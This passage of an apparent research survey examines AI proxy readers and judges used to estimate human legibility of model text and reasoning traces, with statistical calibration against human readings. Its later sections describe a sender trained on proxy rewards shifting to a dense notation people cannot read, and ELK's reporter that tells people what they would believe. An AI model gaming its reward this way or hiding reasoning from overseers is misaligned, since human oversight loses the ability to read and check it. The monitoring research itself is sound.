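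Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, studied the reasons people give for their readability ratings. They used 897 explanations by GPT-4, which people had sorted into elementary, high-school and graduate level. In a sample of 90, people mentioned wording most often, but they also considered whether a school would have taught the topic and whether the text offered a helpful analogy, neither of which a formula that counts syllables can measure.

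Belem and colleagues then used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge on five collections of texts. Its rank correlations with the readability labels ranged from 0.43 to 0.73, depending on the collection and the prompt. On GPT-4's explanations, the judge reached 0.43 to 0.53. A simple count of syllables reached 0.47 on the same explanations, because people tended to rate the longer ones as more advanced. Some of the other labels came from the school grade or difficulty level the text was meant for, so agreement with them doesn't show that the judge can predict what readers find hard.

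Grossman and Chen tested ten open models as judges on 14 collections, and the judges did better than the best formula on only six, according to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026). Thieffry and Martinc's own experiments suggest that judges need clear instructions. When they removed the definitions of the reading levels from the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B's average correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Ratings improved when models reasoned before answering or saw one labelled example of each level.

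Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models from different companies rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. They agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But each model's correlation with the average human rating was only 0.16 to 0.33, so the models' agreement with one another was not evidence that they agreed with people. The annotators agreed so little that their average must have been noisy, and even an excellent judge could not have matched it closely.

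These studies all used stories, school materials, summaries and explanations, not text written for machines, such as BabelTele. Both people and models could read nearly every sentence, so a judge could assume that people would read the text as it did and still do fairly well. The same assumption would produce much larger errors on text that the judge can read and people can't.

Even the everyday writing of current models may differ from the prose in these tests, so a judge's accuracy on older human prose may not carry over to it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* compared nine recent models with human writers. All nine made more use of rare word combinations and of phrases in which an object or idea does something only living things normally do, such as a conversation "eating its own tail". The researchers counted constructions that earlier work had linked to reading difficulty,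 but did not test readers.

### Ratings of reasoning traces

A model's reasoning trace helps it reach an answer and doesn't have to be written for a reader. Emmons and colleagues prompt a judge model to imagine the person who asked the question reading the trace without any tools. A trace gets 4 for legibility if that person could understand all of it, 2 if some parts make no sense, and 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question.

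The prompt includes examples about finding the longest side of a right triangle. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility. This is too strict for users who read German, but it prevents the judge's own knowledge of the language from raising the score. A trace that contains only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it leaves out the steps that lead to 25.

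The researchers checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by altering a trace about a chemistry problem by hand, deciding what scores each version should get, and revising the prompt until the judge gave those scores. They also damaged many traces automatically, for example by changing the language every few words or by encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into strings of letters and digits. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 50%. Strong models can often decode Base64, so this is some evidence that a judge can rate a text as unreadable even when it could read it. But fully encoded text is an easy case, and the study did not test how well a group of people could read any of the traces.

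Emmons and colleagues then rated traces that had led to correct answers on difficult questions. They repeated the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable judge. The table gives average legibility as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model that wrote the traces | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% |
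| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% |

Emmons and colleagues consider the two sets of scores similar. But for the two models with the least legible traces, the shortfall from 100% more than doubled when Flash was the judge, from 0.8 to 2.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and from 2.7 to 6.4 for Qwen3. We would expect this if each judge were partly rating how easily it could follow the traces itself, although Flash may just be stricter.

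A judge's ability can also affect coverage. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that this ability implicitly determines which steps a trace can omit and still get full marks. If a missing step is obvious to the judge, the judge may not predict that a person would get stuck there.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), human participants each rated one of four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, summaries of them, explanations of them written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. R1's traces got the lowest ratings on every measure of interpretability. The 99% score could still be right, because the judge assessed whether a person could follow the traces at all, and on different questions. But a trace can score nearly 100% for legibility and still be harder to read than the alternatives.

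Another judge, GPT-4o, gave R1 much worse marks. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had it rate R1's traces on 100 difficult science questions, and the average illegibility score was 4.30 (higher is less legible). The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with a copy of R1 hosted by a different company, and the average was 2.28. About a fifth of the original traces scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones did. The new copy also gave fewer wrong answers (29% against 40%), so the gibberish probably came from the way the first company ran the model.

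Jose accepted this criticism and added that the judge had also given high illegibility scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. GPT-4o was apparently right that the two sets of traces were very different, but it was sometimes too strict. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning with open models and limitations of using models to detect it.

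Researchers have continued to use such ratings in 2026. Bakker and Anwar used the prompts of Emmons and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, and combined the two grades into one score:

monitorability = √(legibility × coverage)

If legibility is always 4, the combined score equals 2 × √coverage, so only coverage can change it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), coverage rose substantially after training while legibility stayed near its maximum. When nearly every trace gets full marks, the legibility rating can't show which ones people would find harder to read.

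Papers also use "legibility" for different things. The judges in *CLORE* (2026) estimate what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant to the task, so a readable digression counts against the trace. Their instructions mention steps that are "impossible to interpret" but don't specify for whom. *CLORE* averages three models' estimates to reduce the bias of any one judge, but this doesn't remove a bias they all share. Roytburg and colleagues define legibility by how much a partial trace helps a weaker model finish the task. The best-performing models' traces ranked lowest on that measure. A trace may be easy to read and still help a weaker model very little, so a score on one definition can't replace a score on another.

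### Readable sentences and what they do

People can understand every sentence in a trace without understanding how the model used it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports a test of this with traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving simple school mathematics problems. Eighty people answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and offered four earlier sentences as options. Participants had to choose the one whose removal would have made the model write a substantially different target. Levy and colleagues had found the correct answers by removing earlier sentences one at a time and having the model write the target again.

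The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres would be an obvious choice. Without that earlier sentence, the model could presumably still find the distance in the original problem. When the remark about breaking the problem down was missing, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A judge would have no reason to mark any of these sentences as illegible.

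People had to identify which sentence had changed a later one, not which facts the solution needed, so they could follow the whole calculation and still choose wrongly. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they misunderstood the mathematics. The scores also varied between models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% for Qwen3's. But they do show that people can't reliably tell from a readable trace how one sentence influenced another. Emmons and colleagues distinguish legibility from faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A perfect judge of legibility would therefore not detect the problem that Levy and colleagues found.

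Models have difficulty with a similar task. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of a reasoning step by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its final answer. They estimated this probability by having the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace. In one geometry problem, the model made two similar-looking remarks that it might have made an error. The first did not change the probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

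Du and colleagues asked other models to pick out the important steps, which made up about 2% of all steps in the main test. The best prompted judge reached about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that limit when the original answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was correct. Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct solution may contain little usable information about which steps mattered. If so, neither people nor a more capable proxy could learn much about this by reading the trace.

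## Calibrating a proxy reader against people

A proxy's score or a judge's rating is only a guess about human readers until people have read some of the messages. A developer who can pay for a few hundred human readings can use them to correct the proxy's score. Switching to a weaker proxy or filtering out strange-looking text costs less, but the developer still needs human readings to check whether either works.

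### Messages that people and the proxy both read

A human-anchored sample is a subset of the messages that is read by both people and the proxy. The developer should pick it at random, because someone choosing by hand may avoid the long or ugly messages that people find hardest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) treats random selection as essential because the statistical guarantees depend on it.

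People and the proxy then answer the same questions under the same rules. If people can't use a dictionary or search the web, the proxy shouldn't either. A time limit is harder to apply equally, because a model can read a page almost instantly. The closest equivalent to a two-minute limit is probably a cap on how much reasoning the proxy may write before it answers. The time people get should also match how the score will be used. If a company's reviewers will have an hour for each message, a two-minute test would underestimate what they can recover and exaggerate how much the proxy inflates the score.

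The developer also needs to test both kinds of reader without the message, to measure how much they can guess. The proxy can start afresh for every question, but people remember what they have read, so the developer needs either two groups of people or one group that sees half the questions with their messages and the other half without.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human readings for each condition, and a separate set of readings for adjusting the proxy. If someone rewrites the proxy's prompt after seeing where it disagreed with people, the proxy will fit those messages better than new ones, and the correction will underestimate the proxy's errors.

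### Subtracting the inflation

Suppose a proxy succeeds on 90% of 1,000 messages. The developer draws another 100 messages from the same source, and one person and the proxy each read all 100.

| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy succeeds | 60 | 31 |
| Proxy fails | 2 | 7 |

On these 100 messages the proxy scores 91% and people score 62%, so the inflation is 29 points. The difference estimator subtracts this from the proxy's score on the large set:

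corrected score = 90% − (91% − 62%) = 61%

Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The method makes no assumption about how the proxy works or how biased it is, but the proxy must not have been trained or adjusted on the sample. In its basic form, the method also requires both sets of messages to come from the same source.

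With n messages in the sample and N in the large set, the standard error is

√(variance of the differences / n + variance of the proxy's results / N)

For each message, the difference is 1 if only the proxy succeeds, −1 if only the person does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 0.33 − 0.29², or 0.246. The variance of the proxy's results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The standard error is therefore √(0.246/100 + 0.09/1,000), or 5.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 71%.

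If the developer had used only the 100 human readings, the estimate would have been 62% with a standard error of 4.9 points. Adding the 1,000 proxy readings made the estimate very slightly less precise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

corrected score = people's score on the sample + λ × (proxy's score on the large set − proxy's score on the sample)

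A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. If Y is 1 when the person succeeds and 0 otherwise, and f is the same for the proxy, the best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

In the example, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.91 × 0.62, or 0.036, and the variance of f in the sample is 0.082, so λ is about 0.4. The corrected score is 61.6%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Its variance is about 6% lower than that of the score from the human readings alone.

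The predictions helped much more in some of the *PPI++* experiments. In one, which estimated the share of spiral galaxies among 1.4 million images, the classifier was so accurate that both the tuned and the untuned methods gave much narrower intervals than the human labels alone. In another, on deforestation in the Amazon, the untuned method did worse than the labels alone when there were many labels, and the tuned method did better than either.

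The invented sample is still valuable because it reveals inflation that the developer could not have found from any number of proxy readings. The estimate of 29 points has a standard error of 5, so the true inflation is probably between 19 and 39 points. These error figures are valid only if the human readings are independent. If ten students each read ten messages, one or two poor readers could shift the score noticeably, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

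### Why a proxy that nearly always succeeds adds so little

The gain from a proxy depends on its correlation with people from message to message. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human readings that would be equally precise without the proxy:

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n / total number of messages)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy's results and people's. In the example, it is about 0.26. With 100 human readings and 1,100 messages in total, the effective sample size is 106, so adding the proxy's 1,100 readings helps about as much as adding six human ones.

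Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the effective sample was on average 1.57 times the real one. Below 0.2, the proxy isn't worth using. The example's ρ² is only 0.07, and a proxy with the same success rate could have reached at most 0.16, by succeeding on every message that people could read. The proxy succeeds on 91 of the 100 messages, but people fail on a third of those, so its success does little to distinguish the messages people can read from the ones they can't.

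*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* derives a similar rule for comparing two translation systems. When the large set is much bigger than the sample, the share of human ratings a metric saves is about the square of its correlation with people, calculated on the differences between the two systems' scores. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that consistently disagrees with people can save ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected model judge is more efficient than human evaluation alone only under some conditions.

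Developers can use the formula before they collect any readings by trying a range of plausible correlations. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives another way to calculate how many human ratings a given precision requires. Adding more proxies is a poor substitute for human ratings, because shared errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

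The correction is needed even when a proxy agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical ratings, tests on uncorrected scores often detected a difference between two conditions that didn't exist. For several common measures of agreement, this happened most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a proxy can agree closely with people overall while slightly favouring one condition, and if it has little random error, even that small bias can produce a statistically significant difference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* reports a real case from translation, where confidence intervals based only on a language model's ratings contained the true human difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

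To compare two formats, the developer needs human readings of both, preferably of the same documents. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* tested this on six sets of translations. Using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the set. In a decodability test, though, someone who has read a passage in plain English can answer questions about the dense version from memory, so different people have to read the two versions of each document.

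### Handicapping the reader

If a proxy is too capable, the developer could choose a smaller model, show it only a few sentences at a time, limit its reasoning, or tell it to answer as an ordinary reader would. The developer can then compare the proxy's readings with human readings to check whether the change makes it more like people.

Matching the two average scores isn't enough. Suppose the developer from the example tries two handicapped proxies on the same 100 messages, and each succeeds on 62, as many as people do.

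| | Original proxy | Handicapped proxy A | Handicapped proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 60 | 54 | 38 |
| Only the proxy succeeds | 31 | 8 | 24 |
| Only the person succeeds | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Neither succeeds | 7 | 30 | 14 |
| Inflation | 29 points | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with people | 0.26 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Effective sample size | 106 | 166 | 100 |

Neither proxy inflates the score. Proxy A fails mostly on the messages that people can't read, so it adds as much precision as 66 more human readings. Proxy B's failures are almost unrelated to people's, so it adds no precision.

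Proxy B's inflation could also return if the mix of messages changes. Suppose half the messages require arithmetic and half use dense notation. People succeed on 90% of the arithmetic messages and 34% of the notation messages, while proxy B succeeds on 34% and 90%, so both average 62%. If the sender starts using dense notation in 80% of messages, people's average falls to 45% and the proxy's rises to 79%. The inflation is now 34 points, more than with the original proxy.

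Smaller models may well have this kind of profile. In the BabelTele study, even the smallest model answered most of the questions about the compressed text. Making a model smaller weakens many of its abilities at once, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of languages that a particular group of people has never learned.

A limit on reasoning is more promising for dense text. The models in that study wrote more reasoning when they read compressed passages than when they read the originals, so a limit would probably hurt them most on the passages that people also find hard. The researchers didn't test this, and a limit wouldn't affect a model that can read a notation without writing out its reasoning.

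The easiest way to handicap a model is to tell it to act as a less able reader. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cites a study whose title reports that language models can downplay their abilities to fit a persona. But the model still has to decide which questions an ordinary reader would get wrong, so its score depends on a prediction about people, as a judge's rating does, and may be wrong in the same ways.

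Another option is to train a model on human results, but this may work for one model and fail for another. Clark and colleagues studied both sentence memorability and how long people looked at each word of a news article. Without training, the models' estimates explained about 27% of the variation in these viewing times. After training on 303 sentences, GPT-4o-mini's estimates explained 57%, but two open models did worse than before, and the lowest figure was 8%.

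Whichever handicap the developer chooses, the final check needs new human readings. If the developer tries 20 settings on the same 100 messages and keeps the one that best matches people, part of the match will be luck.

### What reading times show about weaker readers

Most of the evidence on how closely a weaker model can imitate human readers comes from reading times. People slow down at words they didn't expect. Psycholinguists predict the time spent on each word from simple properties such as its length, then add a language model's surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve. A large improvement suggests that people have difficulty with the same words the model predicts poorly.

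The formula also fits a scaling factor for surprisal, so a model whose surprisal was exactly half that of people on every word would predict reading times just as well as one that matched them. If a more capable model does worse on this test, the reason can't simply be that its surprisal is uniformly lower.

For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave better predictions of reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the reverse with 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read short stories and ten who read newspaper editorials. On both sets, every model predicted reading times less well than the next smaller model in its family.

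The larger models' surprisal made the predicted reading times too short for nouns and adjectives, especially for names, and too long for function words such as "and" or "might". Oh and Schuler attribute this to memorised text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* gives the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers don't know the answer, so the name slows them down.

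Later studies have mostly confirmed the result for ordinary prose. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that large models had already seen the test passages in training. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that the effect persisted in models trained on text with those passages removed. It describes two other explanations. Large models may predict rare words too well, or human reading times may depend on simple statistics of short word sequences, while large models learn more complex ones. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues for the second explanation.

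These findings suggest several ways to weaken a model, some of which researchers have tried. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training text. Most models of the sizes then in use predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens and got worse with further training. Llama 3, by comparison, was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. But models also needed a certain minimum size to predict well, so a very small model was not the most human-like reader.

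Limiting a model's memory has had mixed results, and a human-like limit does not necessarily lead to human-like difficulties. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites studies in which models predicted reading times better when they could see only a few recent words or when their attention was weighted toward those words. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) instead built forgetting into small models from the start of training. These models kept the last few words perfectly and gradually lost access to earlier ones. They learned language better than models with perfect memory but predicted reading times worse, and none of the usual explanations accounted for it.

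*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply to the view that large models are unlike human readers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier studies had used only the predictions from the last one. Kuribayashi and colleagues also extracted predictions from the inner layers of 21 models. Surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit to the short-story reading times by 23.6 on their scale, compared with only 7.1 for the last fifth. With the right inner layer, large models fit reading times at least as well as small ones.

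A developer could therefore build a weaker reader from an inner layer of a strong model, but the right layer depends on the human task. When people read the same stories by choosing each word from two options, a slower task that requires more understanding, the last fifth of the layers did best (31.8 against 1.6 for the first fifth). *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) also points out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data, which favours any method with many layers. The right layer may also depend on the readers, as *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) links the most predictive layers to how well people know the language.

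These studies measured how long people took to read ordinary stories and news, which reflects effort but not whether they recovered the right answer. A developer therefore can't tell from them which handicap would work on dense messages. The studies do show that models can differ from people word by word, and that one handicap is unlikely to suit every task and group of readers.

### Filtering out text unlike ordinary language

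Developers can also try to remove the messages that cause the most inflation. A simple filter calculates each message's perplexity with a small language model and rejects those above a threshold. It would easily catch whole passages of BabelTele, whose average perplexity was 177, compared with about 10 for the original English.

Short stretches of code, which might contain the only line that matters, are harder to catch because perplexity depends on the average surprisal of the whole message. If 5% of a message's tokens were as surprising as BabelTele and the rest were like the original passages, its perplexity would be about 11, the same as for the ordinary summaries in that study.

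A filter's scores also depend on the knowledge and memory of the model behind it. A fluent paragraph of German has low perplexity for a model trained on German, as does a reference to an obscure fact that the model has memorised. Readers may understand neither. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, models also give a probability of nearly 1 to the words of a passage repeated within a text, while people predict the repeated words less accurately. If a sender invents an abbreviation and uses it 50 times, the filter may flag it only the first few times, even if readers have forgotten what it means.

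The filter would also pass ordinary words with a private meaning, such as "lack" used to mean "be brief", and signals hidden in punctuation, like the semicolons in the loan notes. But it would reject some messages that people can read easily, such as lists of names or part numbers.

The developer therefore still has to measure inflation among the messages that pass. The invented figures below divide the messages from the earlier example into those that pass and those that don't. Overall, the proxy scores 90% and people score 62%.

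| | Share of messages | Proxy | People | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the filter | 80% | 92% | 72% | 20 points |
| Fail the filter | 20% | 82% | 22% | 60 points |
| All messages | 100% | 90% | 62% | 28 points |

The filter removes the worst cases, but the score for the remaining messages is still inflated by 20 points. A developer who reports only that score also leaves out a fifth of what the sender wrote, including about 40% of the messages that people couldn't understand.

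A better use of the filter is to divide the messages into two groups and have people read a random sample from each. With 80 readings from the first group and 20 from the second, the variance of people's estimated score would be 17% lower than with 100 readings drawn from all the messages. The strong proxy reduced the variance by only 6%. In this example, a crude measure of strangeness is a better predictor of which messages people can read than a proxy that succeeds on nearly all of them.

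### An automatic score that matched people

Research on image models has shown that automatic scores can come very close to human ones. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) wanted to know how well people could understand individual units of these models, such as single neurons. In an earlier test, participants saw one set of pictures that strongly activated a unit and another set that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new pictures would activate the unit more.

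*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had given this test to people for units from nine models, with about 30 participants for each unit. The study cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that measures how similar two pictures are. For each new picture, they calculated

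average similarity to the activating pictures − average similarity to the others

The proxy chooses the picture with the higher value, and a larger gap between the two values raises the probability it gives to that picture. The machine interpretability score is the average probability the proxy gives to the correct picture over 20 such tests.

The score correlated with people's results at 0.98 across model averages and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit had only 30 human answers, so chance variation would have limited even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82.

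Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to make new predictions. For each of two models, they took the units that people hadn't yet seen, picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and their accuracy was close to what the score had predicted, with a correlation of 0.85. This is much stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the researchers had fixed the predictions before anyone took the test.

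Several things probably helped. DreamSim was trained to match people's judgements of similarity, so it was already a fairly human-like reader of pictures. The task gave it little chance to use languages or facts that people don't know. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one number to the human results, using 5% of the units, which left little room for overfitting.

A proxy that reads pictures can still become too capable to stand in for people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared other automatic measures of interpretability with people's performance. Measures based on newer and more capable image models generally agreed better with people, but they also often outperformed the participants. The researchers took this as a sign that such measures can be more reliable than people. The same advantage would, however, inflate a decodability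 score.

### When a calibration stops being valid

A correction is valid only for the proxy, sender, kind of message and group of human readers used to calculate it. If any of these changes, the old inflation estimate may be wrong.

A new proxy is the easiest change to deal with. Suppose the developer upgrades the proxy, and its score on the 1,000 messages rises from 90% to 97%. If the developer still subtracts the old inflation of 29 points, the estimated human score rises from 61% to 68%, although neither the messages nor the people have changed. The developer can instead run the new proxy on the 100 messages that people have already read and recalculate the inflation without paying for more human readings. This works only if those messages aren't in the new proxy's training data. Inflation can change with the proxy, which is one reason to follow Arawjo's advice to report the model's exact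 version, prompt and settings.

Each new kind of message requires new human readings, because a proxy that does better than people on one kind can do worse on another. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people and a model had to recognise emotions in partly hidden pictures of faces. The model did better than people when 6% of the pixels were visible. When more than 45% were visible, people made no mistakes and the model was right only about 60% of the time. A correction based on the nearly hidden faces would have lowered the model's score on the clearer ones, where it was already about 40 points too low. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that their score may need different settings for other ways of explaining a unit.

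A change of sender is the most dangerous, because the proxy's score may not change. Suppose the developer trains a new version of the sender that writes more densely. The proxy still scores 90%, but people now score 45%. The old correction still gives an estimate of 61% for people, so the developer has no reason to suspect a problem.

The developer can't assume that a more capable sender will be as readable as the previous one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested features of six image models on people and analysed 377 participants' answers. The four newer general-purpose models were consistently harder to understand than older-style models of the same size, and how well a model performed its tasks did not predict how interpretable it was. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the developer could have discovered the difference only by testing people.

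Even then, a small check could miss the change. If people's true success rate fell from 62% to 45% with the new sender, a test in which 30 people each read one message would have only about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant drop from the original 100 readings. An 80% chance would require about 190 new readings.

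## Training a sender to satisfy a proxy reader

Changing the sender is most likely to cause trouble when the developer has trained the new sender with the proxy's score as the reward. The sender then learns to write whatever raises the score, whether that is clearer writing or a notation that only the proxy can read.

### Choosing the best of eight drafts

The two invented formats from the earlier worked example show how quickly people can lose out. People scored 80% with plain-text format A and 35% with the dense code of format B, while the proxy scored 90% and 95%. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a sender writes a fifth of its drafts in B and the rest in A. A random draft then gives

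proxy: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 95% = 91%

people: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 35% = 71%

Now the sender writes eight drafts of every note, and the developer keeps the one with the highest expected proxy score, meaning the proxy's long-run success rate with that format. Any draft in B beats every draft in A, so the developer keeps an A draft only if all eight are in A. The chance of that is 0.8⁸, or 0.168, and the other 0.832 goes to B:

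proxy: 0.168 × 90% + 0.832 × 95% = 94%

people: 0.168 × 80% + 0.832 × 35% = 43%

The developer sees a gain of 3 points, while people have lost 28.

| Drafts to choose from | Kept drafts in format B | Proxy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 91% | 71% |
| 2 | 36% | 92% | 64% |
| 4 | 59% | 93% | 53% |
| 8 | 83% | 94% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 95% | 36% |

If the developer had used people's expected scores to choose among the same eight drafts, A would have won almost every time and people would have scored 80%.

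The proxy prefers B by only 5 points, but the size of the preference makes no difference here, because the top draft wins by any margin. It does matter in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the sender's parameters to earn more reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the sender's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The ideal result of such training gives each draft a probability proportional to

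starting probability × exp(reward / β)

In the example, the odds of B against A start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(0.05/β). When β is 0.05, the sender uses B 40% of the time and people score 62%. When β is 0.01, it uses B 97% of the time and people score 36%. The penalty does little to keep people's scores from falling unless it is large compared with the proxy's preference for B.

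### Luck, mistakes and real ability

A proxy's score can rise by luck, without any benefit to people. Suppose all eight drafts are in format A, the developer tests each on ten questions, and the proxy's true success rate is 90%. There is a 97% chance that at least one draft gets a perfect score. By choosing that draft, the developer would record a gain of 10 points that disappears with new questions. The chosen draft is no harder for people than the others, so this error wastes effort but does little damage.

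Training can also teach the sender to exploit the proxy's mistakes. A judge may give high marks to a note that opens with a claim about its own clarity, or a model that checks solutions may accept a wrong one written in a confident tone. Comparing the proxy's verdicts with the truth will expose this, but testing on new questions may not, because the proxy may make the same mistake on those too.

In the best-of-eight example, the proxy's score reflects a real ability to read format B. It would score 94% on new questions too, and anyone who checked its answers would find them correct. The usual ways of auditing a proxy therefore miss the problem, and the developer can discover it only by giving the notes to people.

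### What happened with reward models

The best-studied case of training against a proxy is the reward model, a model that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push too hard on one. They avoided the cost of human ratings by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences, then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score continued to rise. For choosing the best of n answers, they fitted

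gold gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The gain is greatest when d equals a/2b, and further optimisation makes the answers worse. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues kept the answering model at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 examples. The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size.

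In the invented example, people's score falls from the start because the drafts differ only in format. Real drafts also differ in clarity, which helps both kinds of reader, so people's score might well rise before it falls. A developer who tested people only early in training would then get a reassuring result.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the amount of training data instead, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons per proxy, with and without noise in the preferences. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold gain they could reach by either choosing the best of many answers or reweighting answers with the exponential formula above. They fitted the results with a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range of M, the square root grows by only about 40%, so the gain improves slowly as comparisons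 are added.

More data helps in these experiments because it makes the proxy a better copy of the gold model. The problem with a proxy reader that understands format B is that it can read text people can't. Making it more capable would reduce its mistakes but might also let it read more such text. The developer therefore can't count on a bigger proxy to solve the problem, though someone who had worked only with reward models might expect it to.

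### Rewarding a reporter for helping another AI

Alignment researchers discussed private codes of this kind several years before the BabelTele study. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the forecast may show a safe diamond even though the predictor's internal state reflects the theft. A second part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening.

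Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information into words. They worry that training will instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. If people label the training examples without mistakes, both reporters give the same answers in training. They differ only when the thief makes the camera show something false.

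The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results*, which it published in March 2022, describes a popular proposal to reward the reporter if its answers are useful to another AI. In the most common version, this second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the answers. A human simulator reveals nothing about a hidden theft, so a direct translator ought to be more helpful. The reward is in effect a decodability score with an AI as the reader, and natural language autoencoders have much the same objective.

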